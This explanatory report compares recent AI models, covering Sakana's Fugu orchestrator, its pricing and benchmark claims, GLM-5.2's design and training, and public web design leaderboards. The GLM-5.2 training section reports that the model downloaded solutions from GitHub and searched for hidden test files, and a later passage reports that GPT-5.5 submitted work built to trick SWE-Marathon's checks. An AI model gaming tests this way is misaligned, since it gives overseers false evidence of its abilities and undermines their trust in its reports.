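Harder versions of Terminal-Bench separate the models better. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks, and Terminal-Bench reported at its release that the best models solved about 34% of them. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 scored 21.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 5.1, a gap of 16 points. The same two models were four points apart on version 2.1.

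Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, so the strongest models rarely or never run out of time. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI have switched to this version. Snorkel AI lists Opus 5.5 in first place with a score of 64.8.

Mythos 5 had the highest SWE-Bench Pro score in the June comparisons, at 80.3. Newer software engineering tests leave more room for improvement. Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's leaderboards with 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench, which sets tasks at the level of a senior engineer, and 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes across several files.

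## Fugu in use: cost, user tests and fair comparison

Sakana ranks Fugu in the same tables as the models it coordinates. A single request to Fugu-Ultra can use several of those models, so the tables partly compare a combination of models with the individual models in it.

### One service or a team

A customer sends Fugu a request and gets back one answer, as with Claude or GPT. Someone who only wants the best answer has little reason to care how many models produced it. The amount of computing a single model uses also varies with its effort setting. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* adds that harnesses such as Claude Code already account for much of what a model can do in practice, and nobody excludes those from rankings.

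The main argument against ranking Fugu with single models is that a team of models uses more computing per answer. If three models beat one, the reason may be the extra attempts rather than how they are directed. Fugu also depends on models that its rivals Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had to train first, even though Sakana describes orchestration as a way to improve performance without more training. Because Fugu can call Opus 4.8, beating Opus 4.8 is weak evidence that Sakana could build such a model itself.

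Ranking Fugu alongside single models is reasonable for someone choosing a service, if the ranking lists cost and delay beside the score. To show that orchestration itself is an advance, Sakana would have to compare Fugu with a single model given the same budget.

### Prices and delays

Sakana AI charges by the token. These are its prices in US dollars per million tokens, with the price for contexts above 272,000 tokens in brackets:

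| Product | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu, from January 5, 2027 | 5 (7) | 0.25 (0.35) | 25 (35) |
| Fugu-Ultra v2.0 | 5 (10) | 0.50 (1.00) | 30 (45) |
| Fugu Max | 2 (2) | 0.25 (0.25) | 6 (6) |

Until January, plain Fugu costs as much as the top model in the customer's pool. A customer with three models in the pool pays one fee rather than three, but may pay the top model's rate for an answer that a cheaper model wrote.

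Fugu-Ultra has a fixed price per token, but the number of tokens can vary a lot. Suppose a task has 20,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output. One pass costs

0.02 × $5 + 0.005 × $30 = $0.25

If three workers each read and write that much, and all their tokens count toward the bill, the task costs $0.75. The Decoder reported complaints about the first version's high token usage, slow speed and poor results. Sakana reports the tokens and cost of every request, so customers can check both on their own work.

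Subscriptions cost $20, $100 or $200 a month. The two higher plans allow 10 and 20 times the usage of the cheapest. Sakana recommends paying by the token for serious work and gives those requests priority over subscribers'.

Sakana says plain Fugu takes about as long as a direct call to a leading model. Fugu-Ultra is slower because some steps have to wait for others to finish. If every worker needs one minute, two simultaneous attempts followed by a merge take two minutes, and a chain of five steps takes five. Work with tools can take far longer. One early user described a run of nearly four hours in which Fugu read a research paper, reimplemented its method and analyzed the remaining gaps.

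### What a test at equal cost would need

A fair test would give every system the same budget per question. If an answer from Fugu-Ultra costs three times as much as one from GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.5 should get three attempts, or one attempt with three times as much reasoning.

Repeated attempts can help a lot. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and its attempts are independent. If it tries three times and the majority decides, it is right whenever at least two attempts are right:

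0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With a perfect checker, one correct attempt out of three is enough, so the figure rises to 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%. An orchestrator that scores 75% on such questions would beat a single attempt but lose to three attempts by the same model.

Repeated attempts don't always help, however. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote over three attempts lowers that to about 35%. If it has firmly learned something false, it will make the same mistake every time. Worker models from other companies could help most on those questions, and a test at equal cost would show how often they do.

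The test should also include a fixed panel of models, such as OpenRouter's Fusion. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* criticizes such panels because the same model always writes the final answer, even on subjects it is bad at. The objection is sensible, but the report's main results table compares Fugu only with single models. Comparing Fugu with a panel that has the same worker models and budget would separate the benefit of using several models from the benefit of choosing them well.

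Nielsen and colleagues came close to an equal-cost test. They let single worker models write five times as much, and the Conductor still did better. However, they used older models and matched the length of the output rather than its cost.

Sakana AI (2026) published a proper cost comparison in November, though only for single models. Its JFinBench has 321 questions from six Japanese financial exams. Sakana ran 12 models on it and cited the AI researcher Noam Brown's argument that a comparison should include the cost of reaching a score. Four of the results, without tools and at maximum effort, are:

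| Model | Score | Cost per question | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.8 | $0.555 | 10,900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.6 | $0.248 | 4,800 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.8 | $0.025 | 6,600 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.9 | $0.253 | 16,600 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash could try each question 22 times for the price of one Fable 5 answer. The table also shows that a low price per token doesn't always mean a low cost per question. Dividing cost by output gives about $15 per million tokens for Kimi K3 and $52 for GPT-6 Astra, but the two cost almost the same per question because Kimi K3 produces far more output.

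Fugu was not among the 12 models. Sakana already had the questions, graders and cost records, so it could easily have added Fugu to test its claims about value for money.

### What customers can't see

Sakana AI doesn't tell customers which models handled a request or how they worked together. It calls this information proprietary and hides it "by design". According to *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task*, the company hasn't disclosed the training datasets or the orchestration recipes either. The technical report does show how often Fugu used each worker on several benchmarks, but a customer can't use those averages to work out how Fugu produced a particular answer.

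If Fugu-Ultra gets worse at a task, the customer can't tell whether Sakana changed the orchestrator, a supplier changed a model, or Fugu picked a different worker. Researchers would have trouble reproducing a result for the same reason. Secrecy also matters to companies that can send data only to approved suppliers. They can remove models from plain Fugu's pool, but would have to negotiate a custom arrangement to do so with Fugu-Ultra or Fugu Max.

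### Is Fugu independent of any single supplier?

At launch, Sakana AI promised that Fugu would route around a provider that restricted access. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did not test this, because neither model was in Fugu's pool.

Plain Fugu should keep working well if it loses one supplier, because it can choose among the remaining workers without the customer changing any code. Quality could still drop. For example, GPT-5.5 was the best worker on LiveCodeBench Pro, so losing it would leave Fugu with a weaker set of workers.

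Sakana says it keeps Fugu-Ultra's pool fixed because the product needs the full pool to perform as it does, and adding a replacement takes two weeks. Both points are harder to reconcile with the promise.

The three worker models Sakana named in June all come from American companies. A US order against one would leave two, but an order against all advanced American models could remove all three. The broader order is the more serious risk for a Japanese customer worried about US export controls.

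Open-weight models, many of which Fugu Max uses, offer better protection because nobody can recall a copy that Sakana has already downloaded. Sakana says that Fugu-Ultra v2 doesn't rely on "individual proprietary frontier models", which could mean that it uses none or only that it could work without any one of them. Sakana could show how much protection the pool gives by switching off each supplier in turn and publishing the scores.

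Customers also depend on Sakana, which sets the price, chooses the workers and decides where to sell Fugu. People in the EU and the wider European Economic Area can't use it because Sakana hasn't finished adapting it to European privacy law and other EU rules.

### What early users reported

Close to 500 people tried Fugu before its release. Sakana AI published several of their comments without names:

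- A software engineer preferred Fugu-Ultra to GPT-5.5 for code review. Other tools flagged about three issues, and Fugu flagged more than twenty.
- An industry researcher used it to map patents and about 20 papers. The work usually took three or four days, and Fugu finished in a few hours.
- A security engineer gave it one instruction, and it completed a security assessment without going beyond the permitted scope.

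These comments show what people used Fugu for, but they are weak evidence of quality because Sakana chose which ones to publish. The code-review comment also leaves out how many of the twenty issues were real. If only five were, Fugu found two more real bugs than a tool whose three findings were all correct, and the engineer had to dismiss fifteen false alarms.

One result from one prompt proves very little, whether it is impressive or poor. A system that succeeds on only 5% of similar tasks will still succeed on the first try one time in twenty, and one that succeeds on 95% will fail just as often. Users also tend to share surprising results, which makes the published ones even less typical. A more useful trial would fix the tasks in advance, run each system several times, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

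### Sakana's own experiments

Sakana also tested Fugu on tasks outside the standard benchmarks and wrote at launch that Fugu "consistently" beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Sakana labels these rivals Models A, B and C and reassigns the labels between experiments, so readers can't tell whether the same rival was strongest throughout.

In AutoResearch, a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. It edits the code, runs an experiment, and keeps the change if the trained model predicts unseen text better, measured in bits per byte (lower is better). Each system ran 123 experiments over about 14 hours, and Sakana repeated the process with three random seeds.

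| System | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Ultra | 0.9774 | 0.0019 | 0.9748 |
| Model C | 0.9781 | 0.0011 | 0.9766 |
| Model B | 0.9793 | 0.0025 | 0.9758 |
| Model A | 0.9822 | 0.0017 | 0.9799 |

Fugu-Ultra's lead over Model C is 0.0007. The standard error of that difference is

√((0.0019² + 0.0011²) / 3) ≈ 0.0013

or nearly twice the lead, so the two could easily be equally good. The lead over Model A is more than three standard errors, which is better evidence, although three runs are still very few. Sakana also says that Fugu-Ultra improved consistency, but its results varied more than those of Models A and C.

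The experiment with classical Japanese letters produced a much larger gap. The writers scattered their characters across the page, so even trained readers find the reading order hard to work out. Each model wrote a program to predict the order from the characters' positions, then improved it over many rounds by keeping the best-scoring versions. An expert had marked the correct order on 25 pages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the expert's order, Fugu-Ultra's program averaged 0.776, Model A's 0.642, plain Fugu's 0.473 and Model B's 0.449. Model C never completed the rounds of improvement.

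This is the most promising of Sakana's experiments, but 25 pages is a small set. If the search used the same pages as the final scoring, the programs may also have adapted to those pages in ways that wouldn't help with new letters. The letter Sakana chose as an illustration exaggerates the gap, because Model A scored 0.24 on it, far below its average, while Fugu-Ultra scored 0.80.

In another test, each model wrote a Rubik's Cube solver from one prompt, and Sakana AI ran the programs on 300 scrambled cubes. Fugu-Ultra's program needed 19.72 moves on average and Model A's needed 19.76, and the two tied on 293 cubes. The other two programs crashed and solved none. The 300 cubes tested only one program per model, and a second attempt might not have crashed.

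In the chess demonstration, Fugu won all four games, which were played without sight of the board. It faced each of the three rival models once and the chess engine Stockfish once, with Stockfish limited to the strength of a good club player. A player no stronger than its opponents would win all four games one time in 16 if no games were drawn, and showcase games are not a random sample.

In the trading test, models bought and sold one unnamed stock over 50 weeks of past prices. Fugu-Ultra turned $10,000 into an average of $11,943 over five runs, a return of 19.4%, while the other models returned less than 15%. The five runs used the same prices, so they show how much Fugu's decisions vary but not how it would do with another stock or in another year. The stock was probably Apple, because the technical report cites a dataset of Apple share prices, and the models' training data may have included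 its price history. Sakana warns that the test doesn't establish general trading skill.

### Fugu-Ultra v1.1, v2 and Fugu Max

Scores from different Fugu releases are hard to compare because the rivals' scores change too. In its April beta table, Sakana AI listed Opus 4.6 at 92.4 on LiveCodeBench. In June it listed the newer Opus 4.8 at 87.8, using Vals AI's result. Fugu-Ultra's June score of 93.2 is 5.4 points above that, but only 0.8 points above the April score for Opus 4.6.

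With Fugu-Ultra v1.1 in July, Sakana AI reported its strongest results on ProgramBench and Terminal-Bench 2.1 and did not change the price. It also made Fugu available inside Claude Code.

Fugu-Ultra v2 followed on September 11. Sakana AI says it came first or tied for first on five of eight benchmarks and was in the top two on seven. The five include SWEFish, a private benchmark based on Sakana's own programming work; without it, the model came first or tied for first on four of seven.

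The largest reported lead is on Chartography, a test of reading charts, where Fugu-Ultra v2 scored 48.3, Fable 5 scored 29.5 and Opus 5 scored 27.3. The gap of almost 19 points is too big to dismiss as a small difference in settings, and it deserves an outside test. Sakana chose Fable 5 for this comparison rather than the newer Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It says that none of these three models was in Fugu-Ultra v2's pool, so the system did not get its results by calling them.

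On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, Fugu-Ultra v2 scored 74.3. Sakana says this beat models that cost three to five times as much per token, but doesn't name them. They are unlikely to be Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, because the JFinBench costs imply a price of at most about $52 per million output tokens for each, 1.7 times Fugu-Ultra's $30.

Sakana claims that Fugu Max, released on the same day, has the best score among similarly priced models on six benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also says that Fugu Max extends the Pareto frontier on seven of ten benchmarks. The Pareto frontier is the set of models for which no other model is both cheaper and scores higher.

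Fugu Max's output price of $6 is about 60% below Kimi K3's, but that is again a price per token. If Fugu Max used two and a half times as many output tokens as Kimi K3 on the same task, its output would cost about the same.

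## GLM-5.2 and the results Z.ai published

GLM-5.2 answers every request itself, so its scores don't depend on models from other companies. Z.ai built it for programming jobs that last for hours and launched it with a post titled *GLM-5.2: Built for Long-Horizon Tasks*. In Z.ai's own results, the model scores almost as high as Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of such work and half as high on another.

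### How the model works

GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the model has 753 billion parameters, of which about 40 billion are active for any one token. Because that is only about 5% of the total, the model takes much less computation to run than its size suggests.

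All the parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different experts. At one byte per parameter, they take up about 753 gigabytes. The model card for that version, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists Dell servers with Nvidia or AMD chips as suitable hardware. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi quotes a user who compressed the model to half a byte per parameter and still needed six professional graphics cards.

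Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion total parameters. The larger count probably includes an extra layer that speeds up output.

The model can take in one million tokens at once, up from 200,000 for GLM-5. For every token it writes, it has to look back at earlier ones, and reading all of them in every layer would take too long. It therefore works in two steps:

1. A small component called an indexer scores every earlier token for relevance.
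2. The layer reads only the tokens with the best scores.

The indexer does little work per token, but it still has to go through the whole context. Z.ai used to run one in every layer. In GLM-5.2, one layer in four runs an indexer and the other three reuse its selections. Z.ai says this cuts computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of one million tokens.

That figure implies that indexers had been doing most of the work. If they took a fraction f of the computation, and sharing cut their part to a quarter, then

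1 − f + f/4 = 1/2.9

which gives f ≈ 0.87. An indexer's work grows with the length of the context, while the rest stays roughly constant. At 100,000 tokens the same arithmetic gives a saving of only about 1.4 times, so users with ordinary requests benefit much less than the headline number suggests.

GLM-5.2 uses speculative decoding to generate text faster. A small draft component predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass and keeps those before the first wrong prediction. Checking several tokens takes about as long as generating one. GLM-5.2 accepts an average of 5.47 tokens per pass, 20% more than GLM-5.1's 4.56.

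### Training

Z.ai trained earlier GLM models with GRPO, a method that compares several attempts at the same task and that Sakana also used for Fugu-Ultra. GLM-5.2's training tasks ran so long that Z.ai had to split each attempt into pieces, which made the attempts hard to compare. Z.ai therefore switched to proximal policy optimization, in which a second model, the critic, evaluates each attempt separately.

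Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.2 cheated during training more often than GLM-5.1 had. According to The Decoder, the model downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched for hidden test files. Z.ai added a filter to flag suspicious commands and a language model to judge their intent. When the system blocked a command, it returned dummy data so training could continue.

Some reports say that Z.ai trained its GLM-5 models on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Z.ai's project page doesn't support this claim, because it lists the training software, slime, but no training hardware. Lists of chips that can run the model don't show which chips Z.ai trained it on, since a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another.

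### Price and licence

Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis notes that GLM-5.1 has the same prices. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a benchmark of very long programming tasks, lists Opus 4.8 at $5 and $25 and GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. A request with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 5 cents with GLM-5.2 and 22.5 cents with Opus 4.8.

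The saving is often smaller in practice because GLM-5.2 uses a lot of tokens. One developer quoted by thezvi found that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, set to medium effort, were both cheaper and smarter than GLM-5.2. A chart from Z.ai shows that GLM-5.2's "High" effort level gets nearly the same coding results as "Max" with far fewer tokens. But Max is the default, so customers who don't change the setting pay for many more tokens with little improvement in coding results.

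On long jobs, the price of input matters more than the price of output. In the runs that Desai and colleagues logged, only about 0.5% of the tokens were new text from the model. Most of the rest was earlier context that the harness resent with every call. Z.ai charges $0.26 per million tokens for repeated input that it has cached. At Z.ai's prices, an average run of 27.2 million tokens would cost about $7 if all of it were cached input and $38 if none were.

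The MIT licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. Other companies can host it, which protects customers from a sudden cutoff more fully than Fugu does. Outsiders can't reproduce the model's training, however, because Z.ai hasn't disclosed the data.

### Z.ai's table

These are the long-task results and two other programming scores from Z.ai's table, as copied by AlphaNeural. The last column is calculated from them.

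| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 as a share of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 74.4 | 75.1 | 72.6 | 99% |
| PostTrainBench | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 | 92% |
| ProgramBench | 63.7 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 89% |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 58 | 70 | 80% |
| NL2Repo | 48.9 | 69.7 | 50.7 | 70% |
| SWE-Marathon | 13.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 50% |

Opus 4.8 is ahead of GLM-5.2 in all six rows, as it is on SWE-Bench Pro and on Terminal-Bench when both models run in Terminus 2. GLM-5.2 is within one point of Opus 4.8 in the first row but scores half as much in the last, so someone who quotes only one row can truthfully report either a small gap or a large one. GPT-5.5 is much closer to GLM-5.2, with three wins each.

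GLM-5.2 does better elsewhere in the table. It scored 91.0 on IMOAnswerBench, a mathematics test, where Opus 4.8 scored 83.5. It trailed Opus 4.8 by about ten points on Humanity's Last Exam.

The four tests of long work ask for quite different things.

**FrontierSWE**, from the company Proximal, consists of open-ended technical problems, such as making a compiler produce faster code or training a model for protein prediction. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and solved almost none of them.

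**PostTrainBench** (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can train other models. The agent gets a small language model, one H100 chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a particular test. Each of four models is paired with each of seven tests, making 28 jobs. In one job, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on about 203,000 examples and hit a time limit with 38% of the work done. It cut the set to 20,000, tried again, and eventually raised the small model's score on a programming test from 0 to 37%.

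Before this training, the small models average 7.5 across the tests, and the versions tuned by their own makers average 51.1. GLM-5.2 scored 34.3, about 61% of the way from the first average to the second.

**SWE-Marathon** has 20 projects that would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. They include writing a C compiler in the language Rust and building a working copy of the chat service Slack. The agent has two to ten hours, depending on the project, and isn't told the limit. It gets credit only if the finished project passes the hidden checks.

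**NL2Repo** gives the agent an empty folder and a long document describing a Python library, and the agent has to build the whole library. The result is then run against the tests written for the original. According to *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the benchmark covers 104 libraries and the score is the average share of tests passed, so a library that only half works can still earn substantial credit.

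### Why the gap ranges from one point to half

Task length alone can't explain why GLM-5.2 comes closer to Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks than on others. It comes closest on FrontierSWE, where agents work the longest, and does worst on SWE-Marathon, where no task allows more than ten hours. Hours are also a poor measure of difficulty. On PostTrainBench, agents spend much of their time waiting for training to finish, while a SWE-Marathon agent may have to keep hundreds of interacting pieces of code consistent.

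Z.ai's FrontierSWE figures are dominance scores, which roughly measure how often a model does better than the others in the comparison. Suppose ten models attempt a task marked out of 100. One gets 60, another gets 30, and the other eight get 5 each. The top model beats all of the other nine, so its dominance is 100%. The second beats eight of the other nine, so its dominance is 89%, although it earned only half as many marks as the first.

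A dominance score also depends on which models are in the comparison. In an 11-model list at CodeSOTA's *FrontierSWE*, which doesn't include GLM-5.2 or Fable 5, Opus 4.8 has 83% and GPT-5.5 has 79%. All four models that appear in both lists score lower in Z.ai's table. The likely reason is that stronger rivals had joined. If Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 half the time and Fable 5 a tenth of the time, adding those two would lower its score from 83% to

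(10 × 0.83 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 12 ≈ 74%

which is close to the 75.1 that Z.ai printed.

The benchmark no longer uses this method for its headline score. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September version, which has 34 tasks, runs every model in the same harness, and reports the average score over five runs.

SWE-Marathon's pass-or-fail rule has the opposite effect and can make a small difference look large. If a project has 50 parts that must all work, a model that gets each part right 96% of the time finishes the project 13% of the time. A model that gets each part right 97.3% of the time finishes it about 25% of the time, nearly twice as often.

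But all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole story, because GLM-5.2 is also far behind on NL2Repo, which gives partial credit.

### How many tasks are behind each score

Desai and colleagues ran every SWE-Marathon task five times, for a total of 100 attempts per model. Z.ai's numbers are consistent with 13 successes for GLM-5.2 and 26 for Opus 4.8. Doroshenko's newsletter lists the same score of 13.0 for GLM-5.2, in fourth place out of 11.

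A model that solves a project once will often solve it again, so the 100 attempts aren't independent. If they were, the gap would be about 2.4 standard errors. If a model always solved or always failed a given project, there would be only 20 independent results, and the gap would be about one standard error. Three projects that Opus 4.8 always solves and GLM-5.2 always fails would account for the whole difference.

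GLM-5.2's one-point lead over GPT-5.5 on this test is even weaker evidence of greater ability. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 submitted work designed to trick the checks in 26% of its attempts, and the checks caught every case. Some of GPT-5.5's failures may therefore reflect cheating rather than an inability to do the work.

NL2Repo has the most tasks of the four. Even in the worst case, where every library passes either all or none of its tests, the standard error of the gap is about 6.7 points. Opus 4.8's lead of 20.8 points is more than three times that, so NL2Repo is the best evidence in Z.ai's table that Opus 4.8 is well ahead on large programming jobs. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 45.1 instead of 50.7, which would put it below GLM-5.2.

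On PostTrainBench the order of GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 isn't stable:

| Where the scores appear | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's table | 34.3 | 37.2 | 28.4 | – |
| *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* | 34.3 | 34.1 | – | 30.7 |
| *TrainExplorer* (2026) | 31.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | – |

Rank and colleagues repeated their tests of leading agents and found that the overall score typically varied by about 2.4 points from run to run. With that much variation, two equally good models tested once each would typically differ by about 3.4 points, which is more than any of the gaps between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 here.

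The harness makes a bigger difference than that. *TrainExplorer* is a harness in which GLM-5.2 picks training methods from a library of over 300 papers and changes one part of the process at a time. GLM-5.2 scored 39.0 with it and 31.7 in Claude Code.

GLM-5.2 may also do better on well-known benchmarks than on new ones. thezvi saw its results get worse as tests became harder to train for, and suspects that Z.ai trained it heavily on Claude's outputs, partly because it often identifies itself as Claude. Identifying itself as Claude is weak evidence of deliberate copying, since text from Claude is common on the web. There is better evidence that it does worse on new tests. The US government's CAISI wrote its own software engineering test to avoid contamination, and GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than Opus 4.6, even though it nearly matched a model two versions newer than Opus 4.6 on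 FrontierSWE.

### The missing Mythos column

Z.ai's table leaves out Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Z.ai had no access to these models when it launched GLM-5.2, so the omission doesn't suggest that it ran the comparison and hid a loss. But it could have copied Anthropic's published scores, as it seems to have done for other rivals' models. Fable 5's scores on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are both higher than GLM-5.2's.

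Scoring close to Opus 4.8 does not show that GLM-5.2 is also close to Mythos. On FrontierSWE, where GLM-5.2 came closest to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 ranked first and every other model was well behind. In a post copied by Backlist, Proximal called this the biggest jump it had seen since releasing the benchmark and reported that Fable 5 worked productively for close to 20 hours on many tasks.

Fable 5 also scored higher than GLM-5.2 on AA-Briefcase, a test of writing business documents, with 1,587 Elo points to 1,266. Under the usual Elo formula, that 321-point gap means Fable 5's document would win about 86% of direct comparisons.

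The exception is PostTrainBench, where GLM-5.2 leads Fable 5 by 3.6 points. thezvi noticed in June that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 both did badly on it, but couldn't explain why. One possible reason is the rule against cheating, which gives a flagged job the untrained model's score. Each flagged job would lower the overall score of a model like Fable 5 by roughly one point, so three or four could account for the gap. Without a count of flagged jobs, we can't tell whether GLM-5.2 is better at training models or just broke the rules less often.

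## Web design rankings: two leaderboards with opposite winners

In June 2026, GLM-5.2 ranked above Fable 5 on one public web design leaderboard and below it on another. Both leaderboards are based on votes by visitors, who compare two websites that unnamed models built from the same request and pick the better one. Neither leaderboard included Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, so Fable 5 is the only Mythos-class model in this comparison.

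Design Arena ranked GLM-5.2 first at building websites in a single reply using HTML, the language of web pages. Code Arena, which belongs to the company Arena, ranked Fable 5 first and GLM-5.2 second at building front ends, the parts of websites and apps that users see.

### The scores and their dates

| Date | Ranking | Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Design Arena, websites | 1,364 | – |
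| June 17 | Design Arena, websites | 1,345 | – |
| June 20 | Design Arena, HTML websites | – | about 1,360 |
| June 11 | Code Arena | 1,665 | – |
| June 16 | Code Arena | 1,654 | 1,595 |
| June 19 | Code Arena | 1,654 | 1,593 |

The Fable 5 scores for June 11 and 17 come from Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a daily log of leaderboards. Gizmochina (2026) reported GLM-5.2's score when Design Arena announced the win. Digital Applied's *GLM-5.2 benchmarks* (2026) copied the June 16 Code Arena scores, and the June 19 scores come directly from Arena (2026).

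Fable 5 therefore led Code Arena by 59 points, then by 61. GLM-5.2's lead on Design Arena is less certain. BestHub's *How GLM-5.2 Surpassed Claude Fable 5 to Top Design Arena Rankings* gives a lead of 27 points, which would put Fable 5 at 1,333. Doroshenko's last score implies a lead of 15, and an AI-generated report on gentic.news implies 10.

Fable 5's score had been falling, so BestHub's 27-point lead for GLM-5.2 may have been correct that day. But BestHub could also easily have mistaken a gain over GLM-5.1 for a lead over Fable 5. Design Arena reported a 29-point gain over GLM-5.1 in a post about its games ranking, copied in Backlist's *@Designarena* (2026), and the gain on websites may have been similar. Gizmochina also lists the 1,360 score under "Code Categories", which may be a broader ranking than the HTML one.

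### What a lead in Elo points means

Both sites use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength s. Model A beats model B with probability

s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. According to Design Arena's *Methodology*, the rating is then 400 × log₁₀(s). If A is rated d points above B, A's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

People call these scores Elo because chess's Elo ratings use the same formula. If A wins 58 of 100 votes against B, it is 58/42 ≈ 1.38 times as strong, and its lead is 400 × log₁₀(1.38) ≈ 56 points. Only differences within one ranking are meaningful. GLM-5.2 scored 1,595 on Code Arena and 1,360 on Design Arena, but that doesn't mean its websites were better on Code Arena.

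A rating's uncertainty depends on the number of votes. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's share of wins has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point corresponds to about seven Elo points, so the standard error of a rating is about 350/√n Elo points.

Arena printed 95% intervals in February that fit this estimate well. A model with 1,625 votes had an interval of ±17 points, and one with 10,054 votes had ±8. The estimate also shows how many votes two models would each need before a lead reached two standard errors:

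| Lead | Expected share of wins | Votes needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 9,800 |
| 15 | 52% | 4,400 |
| 27 | 54% | 1,300 |
| 59 | 58% | 280 |

Code Arena had 391,241 votes on 90 models by June 19. There are no published June vote counts for GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 individually, but each of the top ten models in February had at least 1,600 votes. Fable 5's lead on Code Arena is probably too large to be due to chance.

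GLM-5.2's lead on Design Arena could well be luck. Design Arena treats a model's rating as preliminary until it has about 200 comparisons, when the standard error is about 25 points. If the true lead was only 10 or 15 points, even several thousand votes might not have been enough to confirm it.

### Ranking two models that may never have met

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that Fable 5 joined Code Arena's ranking on June 10 and GLM-5.2 on June 16. By then Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, and Arena noted that it was no longer sampling the model. The two models may have had few or no direct matchups.

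The Bradley–Terry model can still compare Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 through opponents they shared. On June 16 Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,566 points. Fable 5 led it by 88 points, which corresponds to odds of 1.66 to 1 of beating it, and GLM-5.2 led it by 29, which corresponds to odds of 1.18 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives odds of 1.40 to 1 that Fable 5 beats GLM-5.2, or a 58% chance.

This works only if voters' preferences follow a single scale. Suppose voters preferred GLM-5.2's pages to Fable 5's, but preferred Fable 5's to the other models' by a wide margin. Without direct contests between the two, the calculation would put Fable 5 first, and nobody would notice the mistake.

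Fable 5 came back on July 1. Since July 12, its Code Arena score has counted only votes cast after its return, so Arena no longer uses the votes behind the model's well-known score of 1,654. The changelog doesn't give a reason.

Design Arena probably had the same problem in June, because it generates all the websites in a contest at once and couldn't have gotten new ones from a withdrawn model. Its contests also have a different format. Each visitor's request goes to four randomly chosen models. The visitor compares the resulting websites in two pairs, then votes between the two winners, between the two losers, and in a tie-breaker.

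Five votes, each comparing two of the four models' websites, put each website in 2.5 votes on average. The 200 comparisons that Design Arena asks for may therefore come from only about 80 websites per model. One broken page can lose two or three votes, so the real uncertainty is greater than the simple formula gives.

### What visitors ask for

Anyone can vote on either site, whether or not they are a developer or designer, and the voter is usually the person who wrote the request. Digital Applied nonetheless presents Code Arena's result as the verdict of developers.

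The larger difference is what the models are allowed to do. Design Arena's HTML ranking gives a model one reply and no chance to look at the result. On Code Arena, models edit files, run code and search the web, and they often build apps from many files. Arena sorted more than 250,000 requests and found that about 29% were for something modeled on a known product or site, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows. Others were for sales dashboards, browser games or physics simulations.

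GLM-5.2 came fourth in Code Arena's separate HTML ranking and second in its ranking for React, a toolkit for building interactive apps. The two sites' rankings therefore differ even more for HTML than for front-end work in general, so writing HTML doesn't fully explain the difference.

Fable 5 may have an advantage because a model that can test its work can fix a bad first draft. GLM-5.2 can't take images as input, so it can't check a screenshot of its own page. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, was impressed that it ranked so high without image input. Effort settings don't explain Fable 5's lead, since Code Arena listed GLM-5.2 at "Max" and Fable 5 only at "High".

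Even on Design Arena, Fable 5 did better outside the HTML ranking. It came first for games, data visualization and 3D design, with GLM-5.2 second in all three. GLM-5.2 was fourth for interface components.

Arena announced that GLM-5.2 was the top model in six of Code Arena's seven categories, including games and simulations. But GLM-5.2 trailed Fable 5 by 59 points overall, so it could hardly have beaten Fable 5 in six categories. Either Fable 5 was missing from the category rankings or Arena meant the top open-weight model.

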